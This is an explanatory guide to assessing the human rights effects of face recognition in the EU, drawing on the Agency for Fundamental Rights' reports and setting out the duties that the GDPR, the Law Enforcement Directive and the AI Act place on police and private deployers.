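# Human rights impact assessment of face recognition under the guidance of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights

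## Face recognition, the rights it touches and the laws that govern it

Face recognition is software that compares digital images of faces to estimate whether they show the same person. Travellers use it at passport gates, phone owners use it to unlock their devices, and police use it to look for suspects in recorded footage or wanted people in a crowd. Because people cannot change their faces or easily hide them in public, the technology affects privacy, equal treatment and the freedom to protest, among other rights. A human rights impact assessment is a structured study of how an activity may affect people's human rights and what the organisation should do about it. The organisation carries out the assessment before and during the activity.

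The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), an advisory body, recommends a human rights impact assessment wherever face recognition is in use. Data protection law and the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, impose binding duties that overlap with FRA's advice but don't match it. Anyone who writes or judges an assessment needs to know whether a given requirement is law or FRA's advice.

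### How a system matches faces

A camera first captures an image of a face, called a sample. Software finds the face in the image, measures its features and converts them into a template, a numerical description that keeps only what later comparisons need. It then compares this template with one or more others. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, describes this sequence in the consultation version of its guidance for police, *Guidelines 05/2022 on the use of facial recognition technology* (2022).

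The software compares the template *x* from the new image with a stored template *w* and computes a similarity score *s*(*x*, *w*). A higher score means that the two images more probably show the same person. The operator usually wants a yes or a no, so somebody has to choose a threshold *t*, and the system reports a match when *s*(*x*, *w*) is above *t*.

Suppose a camera image scores 0.62, 0.81 and 0.34 against three people on a list. With the threshold at 0.80, the system reports only the second person, but at 0.60 it also reports the first, although the image can show only one of them. Some systems instead produce a ranked list of the closest candidates for an officer to look through.

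The result is therefore always a probability, as FRA's *Facial recognition technology* (2019), the agency's main paper on the subject, stresses. A higher threshold produces fewer wrong matches but more missed ones, and a lower threshold does the reverse. According to the EDPB, either the developer or the user may set the threshold. An assessor should find out which of them did, because a police force that keeps the factory setting has accepted the developer's balance between the two kinds of error.

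Face recognition is also easy to overlook because it is software that an operator can add to existing cameras and image databases. A town with ordinary video surveillance could adopt it without installing new devices, and people in the street would notice no difference.

### Four uses of the technology

Verification is a one-to-one comparison that checks whether two face images show the same person. At an automated border gate, for example, a traveller scans a passport and looks into a camera, and the software compares the two images. FRA points out that verification needs no central database, since the reference template can stay on a passport or a card.

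Identification is a one-to-many comparison, which searches for a face in a database. In live face recognition, a street camera films people as they walk past. The software makes a template of each face and compares it with a watchlist, a set of face images of the people the operator wants to find. British police had tried this by 2019. The operator does not know whether a passer-by is on the list, and most are not. The operator also cannot control the light, the distance or the angle of the face, so FRA expects more false matches than at a border post or in a police station.

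Retrospective face recognition applies the same one-to-many search to images recorded earlier. Kuhlmann's *Government Use of Facial Recognition Technologies under European Law* describes the typical police case, in which investigators search a database of known people for a match to a picture of a suspect, often taken from surveillance footage. Police can also search on a much larger scale, as in Hamburg after the 2017 G20 summit, when they used face recognition to look for offenders in their own videos, private recordings, footage from railway stations and media material.

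These two examples help to explain an apparent disagreement about how serious retrospective use is. Kuhlmann considers the infringement "rather limited" when police match one suspect's image against an existing database. The EDPB warns that later use is not in itself safer than live use. Both can be right, because retrospective searches differ in how many people they affect. A search through hours of crowd footage also processes the faces of bystanders who have done nothing to attract attention.

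Categorisation sorts people into groups without trying to identify them. For example, a shop till may estimate whether a customer is old enough to buy alcohol. Other systems infer sex or ethnic origin, and researchers have tried to infer emotions and sexual orientation. FRA excludes categorisation from its 2019 paper but notes that several inferred characteristics, combined with location data, could in practice identify a person.

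In the AI Act, live face recognition corresponds roughly to "real-time remote biometric identification" and retrospective face recognition to "post-remote biometric identification". "Remote" means the system identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. "Real-time" includes short delays, so an operator cannot avoid the rules for live systems by adding one. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act, reproduces the definitions in full.

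Everyday terms do not always match the technical ones. Some cash machines recognise customers by searching a bank's whole database of faces. The customer may think of this as an identity check, but technically it is identification, because the machine compares one face with many. It is probably not *remote* identification, since the customer walks up to the machine and takes part. An assessor does better to ask how many templates the system compares and whether people take part than to rely on the name in a sales brochure.

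### The Charter, the Convention and the rights at stake

Europeans usually judge face recognition against the rights in two legal instruments. The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (the Charter) binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. The older European Convention on Human Rights is a treaty of the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the EU. Individuals can bring complaints under the Convention to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

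The Charter applies to private companies mainly through legislation, because it does not name them among those it addresses. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, opens with the Charter's right to the protection of personal data, and protecting Charter rights is one of the AI Act's stated purposes. A supermarket that scans its customers' faces must therefore take the Charter into account even though it is not a public authority.

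Besides the obvious rights to privacy and data protection, FRA lists human dignity, non-discrimination, the rights of children, older people and people with disabilities, freedom of expression, freedom of assembly and association, good administration, and the right to an effective remedy and a fair trial. Face recognition can affect some of these rights even when the software makes no mistake. People may stay away from a demonstration if they expect a camera to identify them, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Anyone unaware that a camera has scanned them also cannot challenge the consequences of the scan.

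The EDPB goes further and treats any processing of biometric data as a serious interference with rights, even where the system finds no match and deletes the template at once. Such an interference can still be lawful under Article 52(1) of the Charter if legislation provides for it, if it respects the essence of the rights affected, and if it is necessary and proportionate to a recognised aim. Much of an assessment consists of establishing whether a particular deployment meets those conditions.

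### What FRA is and what it cannot do

FRA began work on 1 March 2007, when it replaced the European Monitoring Centre on Racism and Xenophobia. It is a small agency, with a staff of 105 according to its official EU profile. It provides expertise on fundamental rights to EU institutions, and to member states when they implement EU law. It does so through surveys, comparative research and legal analysis. Amendments to its founding regulation in 2022 made explicit that its remit includes police cooperation and judicial cooperation in criminal matters, the field where the most contested uses of face recognition fall.

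Molnár's *The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights* (2026) sets out the limits of FRA's role. FRA cannot hear individual complaints, has no enforcement powers, and does not set human rights standards. It may not review whether an EU act is lawful, which is a matter for the Court of Justice of the EU, or decide whether a member state has breached EU law. It may publish opinions on general themes on its own initiative, but it still needs a request from an EU institution to take part in the legislative process.

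FRA's paper on face recognition is not legislation, so a police force breaks no rule merely by disregarding it, although the same conduct may well breach data protection law. FRA has influence through other bodies such as the EDPB, which quotes the agency's passage on accuracy at length in its own guidelines. Those guidelines are not legislation either, but the national authorities that sit on the EDPB supervise compliance with data protection law and can act against organisations that break it.

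### When a photograph becomes biometric data

A photograph of a recognisable person is personal data, so data protection law applies to it. The law gives much stronger protection to biometric data, which EU law first defined in the GDPR and in Directive (EU) 2016/680, the Law Enforcement Directive (AI Now Institute, 2023). To count as biometric, data must result from "specific technical processing", relate to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person.

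An ordinary photograph does not meet the first part of this test. Under Recital 51 of the GDPR, photographs are biometric data only when processed through a specific technical means that allows the unique identification or authentication of a person. A colleague may recognise an employee from a staff portrait on a company website, but a machine can use the portrait to pick that employee out of a crowd only after software extracts a template from it. If the law treated every photograph as biometric data, newspapers, schools and families with a shared album would all be handling specially protected information.

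Biometric data processed to identify a person uniquely are among the "special categories" of personal data, alongside data on health, religion and political opinions. The EDPB applies this to both verification and identification, so it covers border gates as well as street cameras. The GDPR forbids processing such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The Law Enforcement Directive allows it only where it is strictly necessary and appropriate safeguards are in place. Under the EDPB's interpretation, posting a portrait online does not clear the way for others to make templates from it, because the person has made public only the picture and not the biometric data that software can extract from it.

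FRA sometimes loosely describes facial images themselves as sensitive data. The narrower legal wording is a safer guide for an assessment because it focuses attention on when the organisation creates a template.

Categorisation is harder to classify because the GDPR and the AI Act define biometric data differently. The EDPB accepts that cameras which only detect faces or recognise emotions may fall outside the special categories, provided that they do not aim to identify anyone uniquely and involve no other sensitive data. The same reasoning would seem to cover the till that estimates age, although the rest of data protection law would still apply to it. The AI Act's definition, however, omits the words about unique identification. Its recital 14, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 14 Biometric data*, refers back to the data protection definitions and then states that biometric data can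 be used to categorise people and recognise emotions. An age estimator may therefore count as a biometric system under the AI Act while processing no specially protected data under the GDPR, so an organisation has to assess it separately under each law.

### Three laws and whom they govern

| Law | Whom it governs | What it regulates |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Companies and most public bodies, including firms outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in it or monitor their behaviour there | Handling of personal data, except for criminal law purposes |
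| Law Enforcement Directive | Police and other authorities with criminal law tasks | Handling of personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, or to carry out sentences |
| AI Act | Mainly providers, which develop an AI system or place it on the market, and deployers, which use it under their own authority | Sale and use of AI systems |

Whether the GDPR or the Law Enforcement Directive applies depends on the purpose of the processing, not only on which organisation does it. A police force that uses face recognition to search for a robbery suspect acts under the Law Enforcement Directive. If the same force uses a face scanner to let staff into the canteen, the GDPR applies. Under both laws, the main responsibility lies with the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data.

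The AI Act applies in addition to data protection law. At an airport, the company that runs the boarding gates may be a controller under the GDPR, while the police who compare passengers with a watchlist are a controller under national law based on the Directive. Both are deployers under the AI Act, and the firm that supplied the software is the provider. None of the three laws covers activities that fall outside EU law, such as those concerning national security. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended the AI Act and postponed its duties for high-risk systems.

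### Three kinds of assessment

"Human rights impact assessment" is the broadest term. It covers any structured study of how an activity may affect human rights, whichever instrument sets the standards. Calling a study by this name does not in itself create a legal duty.

A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) is a human rights impact assessment measured against the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. FRA uses the term in this general sense when it gives advice, but it is also the name of a specific duty that Article 27 of the AI Act places on certain deployers of high-risk systems. A report labelled a FRIA may therefore not be enough to meet the Article 27 duty.

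A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is the study a controller must carry out before processing personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. Article 35 of the GDPR requires it, as does Article 27 of the Law Enforcement Directive for police. Article 27 of the AI Act covers a different study, the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), so references to "Article 27" need to name the law.

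A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) starts from the handling of personal data and is required wherever its legal conditions are met. A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) covers the effects of a system's use on all Charter rights, but it is required only for the deployers and systems that the AI Act specifies. A human rights impact assessment outside those two regimes can have any scope, but it fulfils a legal duty only if it also contains what the relevant law requires.

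## What the Agency for Fundamental Rights asks for

FRA's advice on assessing face recognition comes from four documents: a 2019 paper on live face recognition, a 2020 general report on AI, a 2025 study of high-risk AI and a 2026 report on police use of remote biometric identification. The 2019 paper contains the most detailed list of conditions for face recognition, and the later reports add evidence about how organisations carry out assessments.

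### Dates and wording

FRA released the face recognition paper on 27 November 2019, and French and German versions were available by March 2022. Many authors cite it as a 2020 publication because its PDF carries a 2020 copyright date. It is then easily confused with *Getting the future right*, FRA's general report on AI, which came out in December 2020. The two documents have different subjects and rest on different evidence, so a citation to "FRA 2020" needs the title as well.

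FRA can recommend an impact assessment but cannot require one, although it uses the word "must" in several of its 2019 conclusions. In some places the word reflects a binding rule, for example where FRA recalls that the Charter requires independent supervision of data processing. Elsewhere it expresses FRA's own judgement. An assessor who wants to present one of these conclusions as a legal duty needs to cite the rule behind it rather than the conclusion itself.

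### The evidence behind the 2019 paper

Between March and May 2019, FRA carried out eleven interviews in countries such as Germany, France and the United Kingdom, then still a member state. It spoke with experts and with national authorities that were testing face recognition. The rest of the paper draws on published research and an analysis of EU and Council of Europe law.

FRA had little practice to study at the time. It found few national police forces using live face recognition, and almost no case law apart from one British judgment that was not yet final. But Hungary planned to install 35,000 cameras with face recognition capabilities, and the Czech government had approved an increase from 100 to 145 face recognition cameras at Prague airport. Sweden's data protection authority had just allowed police to compare surveillance footage with a watchlist of more than 40,000 pictures.

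Eleven interviews can show what authorities were testing and planning, but not how often police stopped the wrong person or how many people avoided a place because of its cameras. FRA's conclusions therefore rest mainly on legal reasoning. They can help an assessor decide which questions to ask about a deployment, but they do not prove that a particular effect occurs in practice.

The paper also analyses only live use by police and border authorities. It leaves out categorisation and the long-term effects on democracy of processing large numbers of faces. It mentions private uses only as background, such as a football club that identifies banned fans at its stadium and companies that analyse the faces of job candidates. A supermarket can use FRA's list of rights, but the paper does not work through an example of a shop.

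It is less clear how FRA's guidance applies to retrospective searches. FRA describes live face recognition as the comparison of camera footage with images in databases, but doesn't specify how soon the comparison has to happen. The AI Act's category of "real-time" identification is narrower. Much of FRA's reasoning is still useful to a police force that searches last week's footage, but the passages about live cameras may not all apply.

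### Conditions for using the technology

The paper ends with eight conclusions. In the first, FRA asks for a clear and sufficiently detailed legal framework for deploying and using face recognition. Whether a use is necessary and proportionate depends on its purpose and on the safeguards for the people whose faces the system processes. FRA considers some forms of the technology unlawful because they intrude so deeply that they damage the core of a right.

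The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the European Commission, took a similar position in April 2019. According to FRA, it recommended that use be proportionate and clearly warranted by existing laws. An assessor should therefore look for the provision that authorises the particular deployment. A general police power to prevent crime would do little to address FRA's concern if it contained no rules on watchlists, locations or the deletion of images.

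FRA also wants a stricter test of necessity and proportionality for identification than for verification, because identification poses a greater risk to people's rights. Suppose a passport gate verifies a traveller's identity by comparing their face with their passport photograph, while a camera at a railway station scans 20,000 people in a day to look for 50 suspects. Nearly everyone the camera scans is of no interest to the police. The police therefore need a stronger justification for the camera than the border authority needs for the gate, even if both use the same software.

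FRA recommends that live face recognition in public places remain exceptional. People may not know that a system is scanning them, and errors are more common than in controlled settings. FRA also takes seriously the public's fear that the technology gives the state too much power over individuals. It would limit live use to combating terrorism and other serious crime, and to finding missing people and victims of crime.

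This condition applies to the watchlist as well as to the stated purpose of an operation. A police force might justify a deployment by the search for a murder suspect and then add several hundred people with unpaid fines to the same list. Searching for those people would not fit FRA's advice, even though searching for the suspect would. An assessment should name each category of people on the watchlist and justify including it.

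FRA also considers where cameras are placed, and distinguishes sports or cultural events from gatherings at which people exercise their fundamental rights, such as demonstrations. Because of the chilling effect on protest, FRA finds it difficult to imagine when using face recognition on demonstrators would be necessary and proportionate. This is not a call for a complete ban, but police would need a very strong justification for such use.

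The effects of a fixed camera are harder to assess because the activity in front of it changes. The same square may hold a Christmas market one week and a protest the next. An assessment that describes only the market would miss the more serious effect on protesters. The operator needs to decide in advance when to switch off face recognition and who has the authority to switch it back on.

### Errors, stops and contracts

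Because a match is only a probability, some alerts will point to the wrong person. FRA asks authorities to keep these errors to a minimum and illustrates the problem with results from a police test in Berlin. It also asks officers to treat with dignity everyone they stop after an alert.

The second request concerns police conduct, so better software cannot satisfy it. Even one false alert in a day could lead officers to search an innocent person in public, in front of their children. An assessor should therefore read the instructions for officers as well as the accuracy figures. The instructions might tell officers to compare the two images before approaching anyone, explain the reason for the stop, and end it promptly once the mistake becomes clear.

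Public authorities usually buy face recognition from private companies, so FRA also wants them to write fundamental rights requirements into technical specifications and contracts, especially on data protection and non-discrimination. FRA suggests an approach similar to the EU's 2014 directive on public procurement, which encouraged authorities to consider social goals when they buy goods and services. An authority could require the supplier to include data protection experts and human rights specialists in its development team. It could also set high quality standards to reduce false identifications and differences in performance between women and men or between ethnic groups.

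A police force that begins its assessment after buying a system may lack the information to finish it. Before signing a contract, the force can ask the supplier for test results for different groups, the right to change the threshold and access for an independent tester. The supplier has less reason to agree after the force has signed.

### The assessment and independent oversight

FRA describes a fundamental rights impact assessment as an essential tool wherever face recognition is used, including for uses that its paper did not analyse. The assessment should examine all the rights that a deployment affects, so a study of privacy alone would not meet FRA's standard.

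To carry out such an assessment, a public authority needs information from the company that made the system. FRA holds that trade secrets and confidentiality should not prevent the authority from getting it. An assessor rarely needs the source code. Error rates for different groups, the test conditions, the effect of changing the threshold and the system's known limits are usually more useful. The authority can agree to keep sensitive parts confidential, since a supplier may reasonably worry that competitors could exploit details of its software.

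FRA's advice does not give an authority a right to this information. If the supplier refuses to provide it, the authority has to rely on its contract or on a legal duty that binds the supplier. If neither helps, the assessor should record what is missing, explain how that affects the decision, and not assume that an unknown error rate is low.

In its last conclusion, FRA calls for independent supervisory bodies to monitor developments closely, because it expects the technology to keep changing, which makes its effects on rights hard to predict. These bodies need sufficient powers, resources and expertise. Resources were still a problem seven years later, when *Stronger awareness and resources needed for effective data protection in law enforcement* (FRA, 2026) called for more resources, training and guidance for data protection authorities, police and prosecutors.

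Several binding rules overlap with FRA's conclusions, though none of them makes the conclusions themselves binding.

| FRA's advice in 2019 | Related binding rule |
|---|---|
| Adopt a detailed legal framework | Article 52(1) of the Charter allows limits on rights only if the law provides for them |
| Apply a stricter test to identification than to verification | The Charter's test of necessity and proportionality covers both, without a separate test for identification |
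| Keep live use exceptional | Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits police use of real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with listed exceptions |
| Consider camera placement and avoid use on demonstrators | Article 12 of the Charter protects freedom of assembly, but does not mention cameras |
| Keep wrong flags to a minimum and treat people with dignity | Data protection law demands accurate personal data, and Article 1 of the Charter protects human dignity |
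| Put rights requirements into contracts | Data protection law allows controllers to use only those outside processors that offer sufficient guarantees |
| Assess all affected rights | Data protection law and Article 27 of the AI Act require assessments in specified cases |
| Ensure independent oversight | Article 8(3) of the Charter requires an independent authority to supervise compliance with data protection rules |

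### Opinion 2 of the 2020 report

In *Getting the future right*, FRA extended its advice on impact assessments from face recognition to AI in general. In Opinion 2, addressed mainly to the EU legislator, FRA recommended that the EU consider making impact assessments mandatory and that these cover the full range of fundamental rights. Both public and private organisations would have to carry out an assessment before using any AI system.

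FRA wanted the length and depth of each assessment to depend on the type and scope of the technology, how complex and automated it is, and how much harm it could cause. A basic screening would help identify possible effects on rights and make staff aware of them. A few questions might show that a spam filter needs little further assessment, while a live camera network would need a much deeper study.

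In Opinion 2, FRA also recommended that organisations repeat the assessment regularly during deployment, where appropriate, and draw on good practice from other fields. For face recognition, it would be sensible to reassess after enlarging the watchlist, updating the software, lowering the threshold or moving the system from a railway station to a public square. Each change can alter who is affected by errors or whose rights are at stake.

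The process should be transparent, and organisations should publish the results and recommendations as far as possible. Police may have good reasons to withhold the names on a watchlist or the details of a current investigation, but they have less obvious need to withhold the rights they considered, the error rates they found or the safeguards they adopted. Publishing the assessment with limited omissions would follow FRA's advice better than keeping it all secret.

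FRA also recommended that the law require companies and public administrations to collect the information needed for a thorough assessment. It asked the EU and member states to consider support such as funding, guidelines, training and awareness-raising, particularly for the private sector. They should also consider using existing checklists and self-evaluation tools, including those of the High-Level Expert Group. An organisation can therefore start from an existing questionnaire, as long as it covers all the relevant rights and fits the deployment.

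Opinion 2 was a proposal for future legislation, and Article 27 of the AI Act later imposed a narrower duty. A company outside that duty can still follow Opinion 2 voluntarily. It should describe the resulting assessment as good practice and check separately whether data protection law requires a data protection impact assessment.

### How organisations assessed AI in practice

The 2020 report draws on many more interviews than the face recognition paper. FRA's researchers spoke to 91 people who worked with AI in public administrations and private companies, and to ten experts on its effects. The interviews with users covered Estonia, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Spain. FRA concentrated on social benefits, predictive policing, health services and targeted advertising, so the evidence is about assessing AI in general.

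Chapter 5 covers impact assessments in practice and is useful for planning one because it shows what organisations tend to leave out. Interviewees said they had carried out data protection impact assessments as the law required, but these took different forms. Earlier checks of AI systems were mainly technical and rarely covered wider effects on fundamental rights.

Some interviewees saw no need for a fundamental rights impact assessment because their system did not appear to affect rights negatively. This reasoning is circular, since an organisation cannot know whether a system affects rights until it has checked. FRA's proposed screening lets an organisation justify a short assessment with recorded answers rather than an impression.

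The interviewees all knew about data protection, and most recognised that AI could discriminate, but many were unsure what these rights meant for their own work. People in private companies were often less aware of other rights, such as access to justice, and some thought that checking for effects on rights was their clients' responsibility.

This last finding helps explain why FRA stresses the exchange of information between suppliers and authorities. A supplier may leave bias testing to the police because they choose the watchlist and the location, while the police may assume that the supplier tested the software for bias before selling it. Both views are partly reasonable, but if neither side tests the system, nobody will know whether it makes more mistakes with some groups in the lighting at the actual site. A contract or assessment plan should state who carries out that test.

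The interviews show that an organisation can complete a data protection impact assessment without considering other fundamental rights. An assessor who receives such an assessment should therefore check whether it also covers rights such as freedom of assembly and the right to an effective remedy. The interviews are not a representative sample of European organisations, so they cannot show what share neglects fundamental rights.

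### The 2025 study of high-risk AI

FRA called for mandatory assessments in 2020. Because of the AI Act, by 2025 it could ask whether organisations were ready to carry them out. It based its new study on 38 interviews in five countries. *Publications and Data*, FRA's list of its documents, dates the study 4 December 2025. That date is better to cite than the beginning of January 2026, which Riehle (2026) gives in *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems*.

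FRA's interviewees included people who develop, sell and use AI. Riehle reports that the study covers education, employment, migration, law enforcement and public benefits. Many interviewees did not know how to assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights systematically. They tended to focus on data protection and pay less attention to other rights.

This resembles the result of the 2020 interviews, although the two samples are too small and too different to measure a trend. The interviewees did not yet have to comply with the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, so the findings are evidence of how prepared organisations were, not of how they behave once the duties apply.

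FRA warned that the Act's broad definitions of an AI system and of high-risk AI could create loopholes. It recommended interpreting "AI system" broadly, because simple software can also harm people's rights. It also wanted a clear and narrow interpretation of the exceptions that let a provider treat certain systems as not high-risk, for instance because they perform only a preparatory task.

Face recognition shows why the second point matters. Suppose software searches a police database and returns a ranked list of ten faces, and a detective then chooses whom to investigate. The software determines which ten people the detective considers, and someone who resembles the suspect may come under suspicion only because of that list. A supplier might still describe the ranking as mere preparation for a human decision. FRA's advice gives the assessor good reason to examine the supplier's classification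 before accepting it, but the assessor must apply the Act to decide whether it is correct.

FRA also called for practical guidance on fundamental rights impact assessments, and for more research and testing to establish which risks arise and which safeguards work. It considered self-assessment useful only with effective oversight by bodies that have enough staff, money and expertise in fundamental rights. Until there is evidence that a safeguard works, an assessment should not claim that it reduces a risk merely because the safeguard is common. If an assessment states that "an officer reviews every match", for example, it should also include information on how often officers reject wrong matches.

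### The 2026 report on remote biometric identification

FRA returned to face recognition with a report on police use of remote biometric identification, which it dates to 30 September 2026. FRA began work on the report in January 2023, according to its project page, *Remote biometric identification for law enforcement purposes*. By then, the European Parliament had asked the Commission in January 2021 to consider a moratorium on face recognition systems if necessary, and the Commission had proposed the AI Act that April.

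The new report is broader than the 2019 paper because it covers remote biometric identification, of which face recognition is the most common form. *La Agencia Europea de los Derechos Fundamentales reclama más controles*, an article in the Spanish trade publication Interempresas, also mentions voice recognition and puts the number of countries in the study at seven.

FRA combined legal analysis with interviews of law enforcement practitioners and other experts, observations of police work and a public survey in selected member states. Observation lets researchers see how officers use a system, which the eleven interviews of 2019 could not do, although officers may behave more carefully when someone is watching.

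The survey includes members of the public, who were not part of the 2019 interviews. FRA's record of the project describes a plan for two small surveys, with 300 interviews at six public locations in two member states where police use the technology. Such a survey can show what people who pass the cameras think, but it would not represent public opinion across the EU, and it would miss anyone who avoids those locations because of the cameras. An assessor concerned about a chilling effect should therefore also speak to people who stay away, for example through protest groups or local associations.

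FRA found that police in a growing number of member states use remote biometric identification or are considering it. In 2019 it had described examples of live use as sparse. The agency accepts that the technology can support public security and protect people from crime, but considers the risks to fundamental rights serious. The trade press account in Interempresas also highlights accuracy, the conditions of use and the consequences of misidentification.

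FRA's main recommendation is a comprehensive legal basis for police use of face recognition, including defined purposes, limits on identifying people at peaceful assemblies or political gatherings, independent oversight and fundamental rights impact assessments. It wants all of these in place before police deploy the technology.

Most of these elements appeared in the 2019 conclusions, but FRA now presents them as parts of one legal framework. In the 2019 paper, FRA said that authorities should carry out an impact assessment in any context. In the 2026 recommendation, the assessment is also one of the safeguards that must exist before deployment, along with rules on purpose and oversight. A police force cannot create those rules by itself, so a careful assessment by the force would not make up for missing legislation.

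In 2019, FRA left each authority to judge whether using face recognition on demonstrators could ever be proportionate. Its 2026 recommendation would set limits in the legal basis itself, and it also mentions political gatherings. Identifying people at a campaign rally in a hired hall could reveal their political opinions much as it could at a street protest.

FRA's emphasis on timing also matters for pilot projects. A trial that uses a real watchlist on a public street exposes passers-by to the same comparison and the same risk of a mistaken stop as a permanent operation, even if it lasts only two weeks and the police force runs it to gather information for its assessment. The force can follow FRA's advice by assessing the trial before it starts, or by first testing the software on volunteers.

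## Deciding which assessments the law requires

FRA recommends an impact assessment for every use of face recognition, but the law requires one only in certain cases. An organisation can find out what it owes by answering four questions in order:

1. Is it a police force or similar authority acting for criminal law purposes, or is it anyone else?
2. Does the AI Act forbid the use, class the system as high-risk, or do neither?
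3. If the system is high-risk, is the deployer a public body or a private provider of public services?
4. Has the duty started to apply?

Question 1 determines which law governs the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The other three determine whether the deployer must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), and from what date.

### The data protection assessment

A police force looking for a suspect follows the rules on data protection impact assessments in Article 27 of the Law Enforcement Directive, as transposed into national law. A supermarket, an airline or a hospital follows those in Article 35 of the GDPR. A private body can also come under the Directive if national law has given it public powers to prevent or prosecute crime.

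Both articles require an assessment when processing is likely to result in a high risk, and both mention new technology as a factor that makes this more likely. The GDPR also lists situations that always require a DPIA, including large-scale processing of special categories of data and large-scale, systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area. A shop chain that scans every customer's face, for example, does both.

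The Directive contains no such list, so the police have to apply the general test, but the answer is rarely in doubt. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the AI Act's prohibited practices give AI face recognition, surveillance cameras and body-worn cameras as examples of technologies that call for a DPIA in publicly accessible spaces.

Small private uses are harder to judge. A twelve-person office that uses face recognition to unlock its front door is processing special category data, though hardly on a large scale. It must still apply the general test and check its national data protection authority's list of operations that need a DPIA. If the office concludes that it doesn't need one, it should write down why.

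The GDPR exempts some processing from a DPIA. A national authority may publish a list of operations that need no DPIA. A controller that acts under a legal obligation or performs a public task may also be exempt if a law regulates the specific processing and the legislator has already assessed its impact on data protection. A general law on public security would not be enough. The Directive has no equivalent exemption for police.

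One DPIA may cover several similar operations with similar risks. A retailer could assess forty near-identical shops together, but it would need to consider a branch inside a hospital separately, because the cameras there could reveal who is visiting a clinic.

### Forbidden, high-risk or neither

An assessor should check the AI Act's prohibitions before its assessment duties, because no assessment can make a forbidden use lawful. Besides live police use, Article 5 forbids AI systems that build face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or surveillance footage. It also forbids systems that use people's biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. The assessor should therefore ask the supplier where its reference images came from and what else the software infers from a face.

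The ban on real-time remote biometric identification applies only to law enforcement, by the police or by others acting on their behalf. According to the European Commission, a transport company acts on behalf of the police if the police ask it to secure the network under their instructions and supervision, but a bank that looks for fraudsters for its own purposes does not. By the same reasoning, a supermarket that scans for known shoplifters on its own initiative is outside this ban, although it must still comply with the GDPR. If the police supplied the watchlist and directed the search, the ban could apply.

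The ban is also limited to publicly accessible places, whoever owns them. Shops, stadiums and ticketed concert halls count, but workplaces that people enter with a badge normally don't, and neither do prisons or border control areas. In an airport, the ban covers a police camera in the departures hall but not one in the passport control area, though the second camera may still be part of a high-risk system.

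Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk. Its first point includes remote biometric identification, whether live or retrospective, by public or private deployers. A supermarket's live watchlist and a detective's search through old footage are therefore both high-risk by default.

Article 6(3) contains the exceptions for preparatory and similar tasks, which FRA wants interpreted narrowly. They do not apply to systems that profile people. A provider that relies on an exception must document its reasoning, so the deployer should ask for that document.

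### Why verification usually falls outside the high-risk class

Annex III's entry on remote identification excludes biometric verification systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a specific person is who they claim to be. Passport gates are the standard example. The legislator excluded such systems because, according to recital 17, they probably have a minor effect on people's rights compared with systems that can process many people without their active involvement.

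Active involvement matters even when the comparison is one-to-many. The European Commission describes a power plant where people present their faces to a camera at the entrance and software searches a database of those allowed in. It treats this as access control, not *remote* identification. It takes the same view of metro passengers who walk up to a sensor that serves as their ticket, but not of people filmed by surveillance cameras on the station ceiling.

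A sign announcing the cameras does not change this, because people must step "actively and consciously" in front of a camera whose position encourages them to take part. A supermarket's watchlist system would not count as access control even if the supermarket put a notice on the door.

The exclusion does not cover a boarding gate that also compares each passenger with a list of wanted people, because confirming identity is then no longer its sole purpose. Annex III also covers other fields, such as employment, so a system that checks workers' faces and uses the results to monitor their performance could be high-risk for that reason. Verification still involves special category data under the GDPR, so the operator of an ordinary gate may have to carry out a DPIA even though the AI Act does not require a FRIA.

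### Which deployers owe a fundamental rights assessment

The amended text of the European Union's *Article 27* requires only some deployers of high-risk systems to carry out a FRIA. They are bodies governed by public law, private entities that provide public services, and any deployer of a system that assesses creditworthiness or sets the price of life and health insurance. High-risk systems for critical infrastructure, such as those that manage road traffic or the electricity supply, are exempt.

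Police forces and town councils clearly have this duty. The phrase "private entities providing public services" is less precise. Recital 96, which accompanies the European Union's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, links such services to tasks in the public interest and mentions education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice. A private hospital that scans visitors for people it has banned would therefore probably have to carry out a FRIA, but a supermarket that does the same would not, even though most people depend on shops.

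Private railway and airport companies are a borderline case. The recital doesn't mention transport, but it presents its list as examples. A company that runs trains under a public service contract has good reason to assume that the duty covers it. A bank must carry out a FRIA for software that scores loan applicants, but that requirement doesn't cover a camera used to spot known robbers.

The duty applies to the deployer's first use of the system. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on its own earlier assessment or on one by the provider. It must update the information when something relevant changes. Once the assessment is done, the deployer must report the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the AI Act. Deployers may be exempt from reporting if an authority has allowed a system onto the market early for exceptional reasons, such as public security,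 but they still have to do the assessment.

### Live use by police

Article 5 allows police to use real-time identification in publicly accessible places only if it is strictly necessary for one of three kinds of purpose:

- finding specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
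- locating or identifying a person suspected of an offence listed in Annex II, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if national law punishes it with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

The list does not include shoplifting, unpaid fines or general crime prevention. The European Commission gives the example of police scanning a street because of concerns about security and overcrowding, which it treats as prohibited. This limit is binding, unlike FRA's similar advice that live use should be exceptional.

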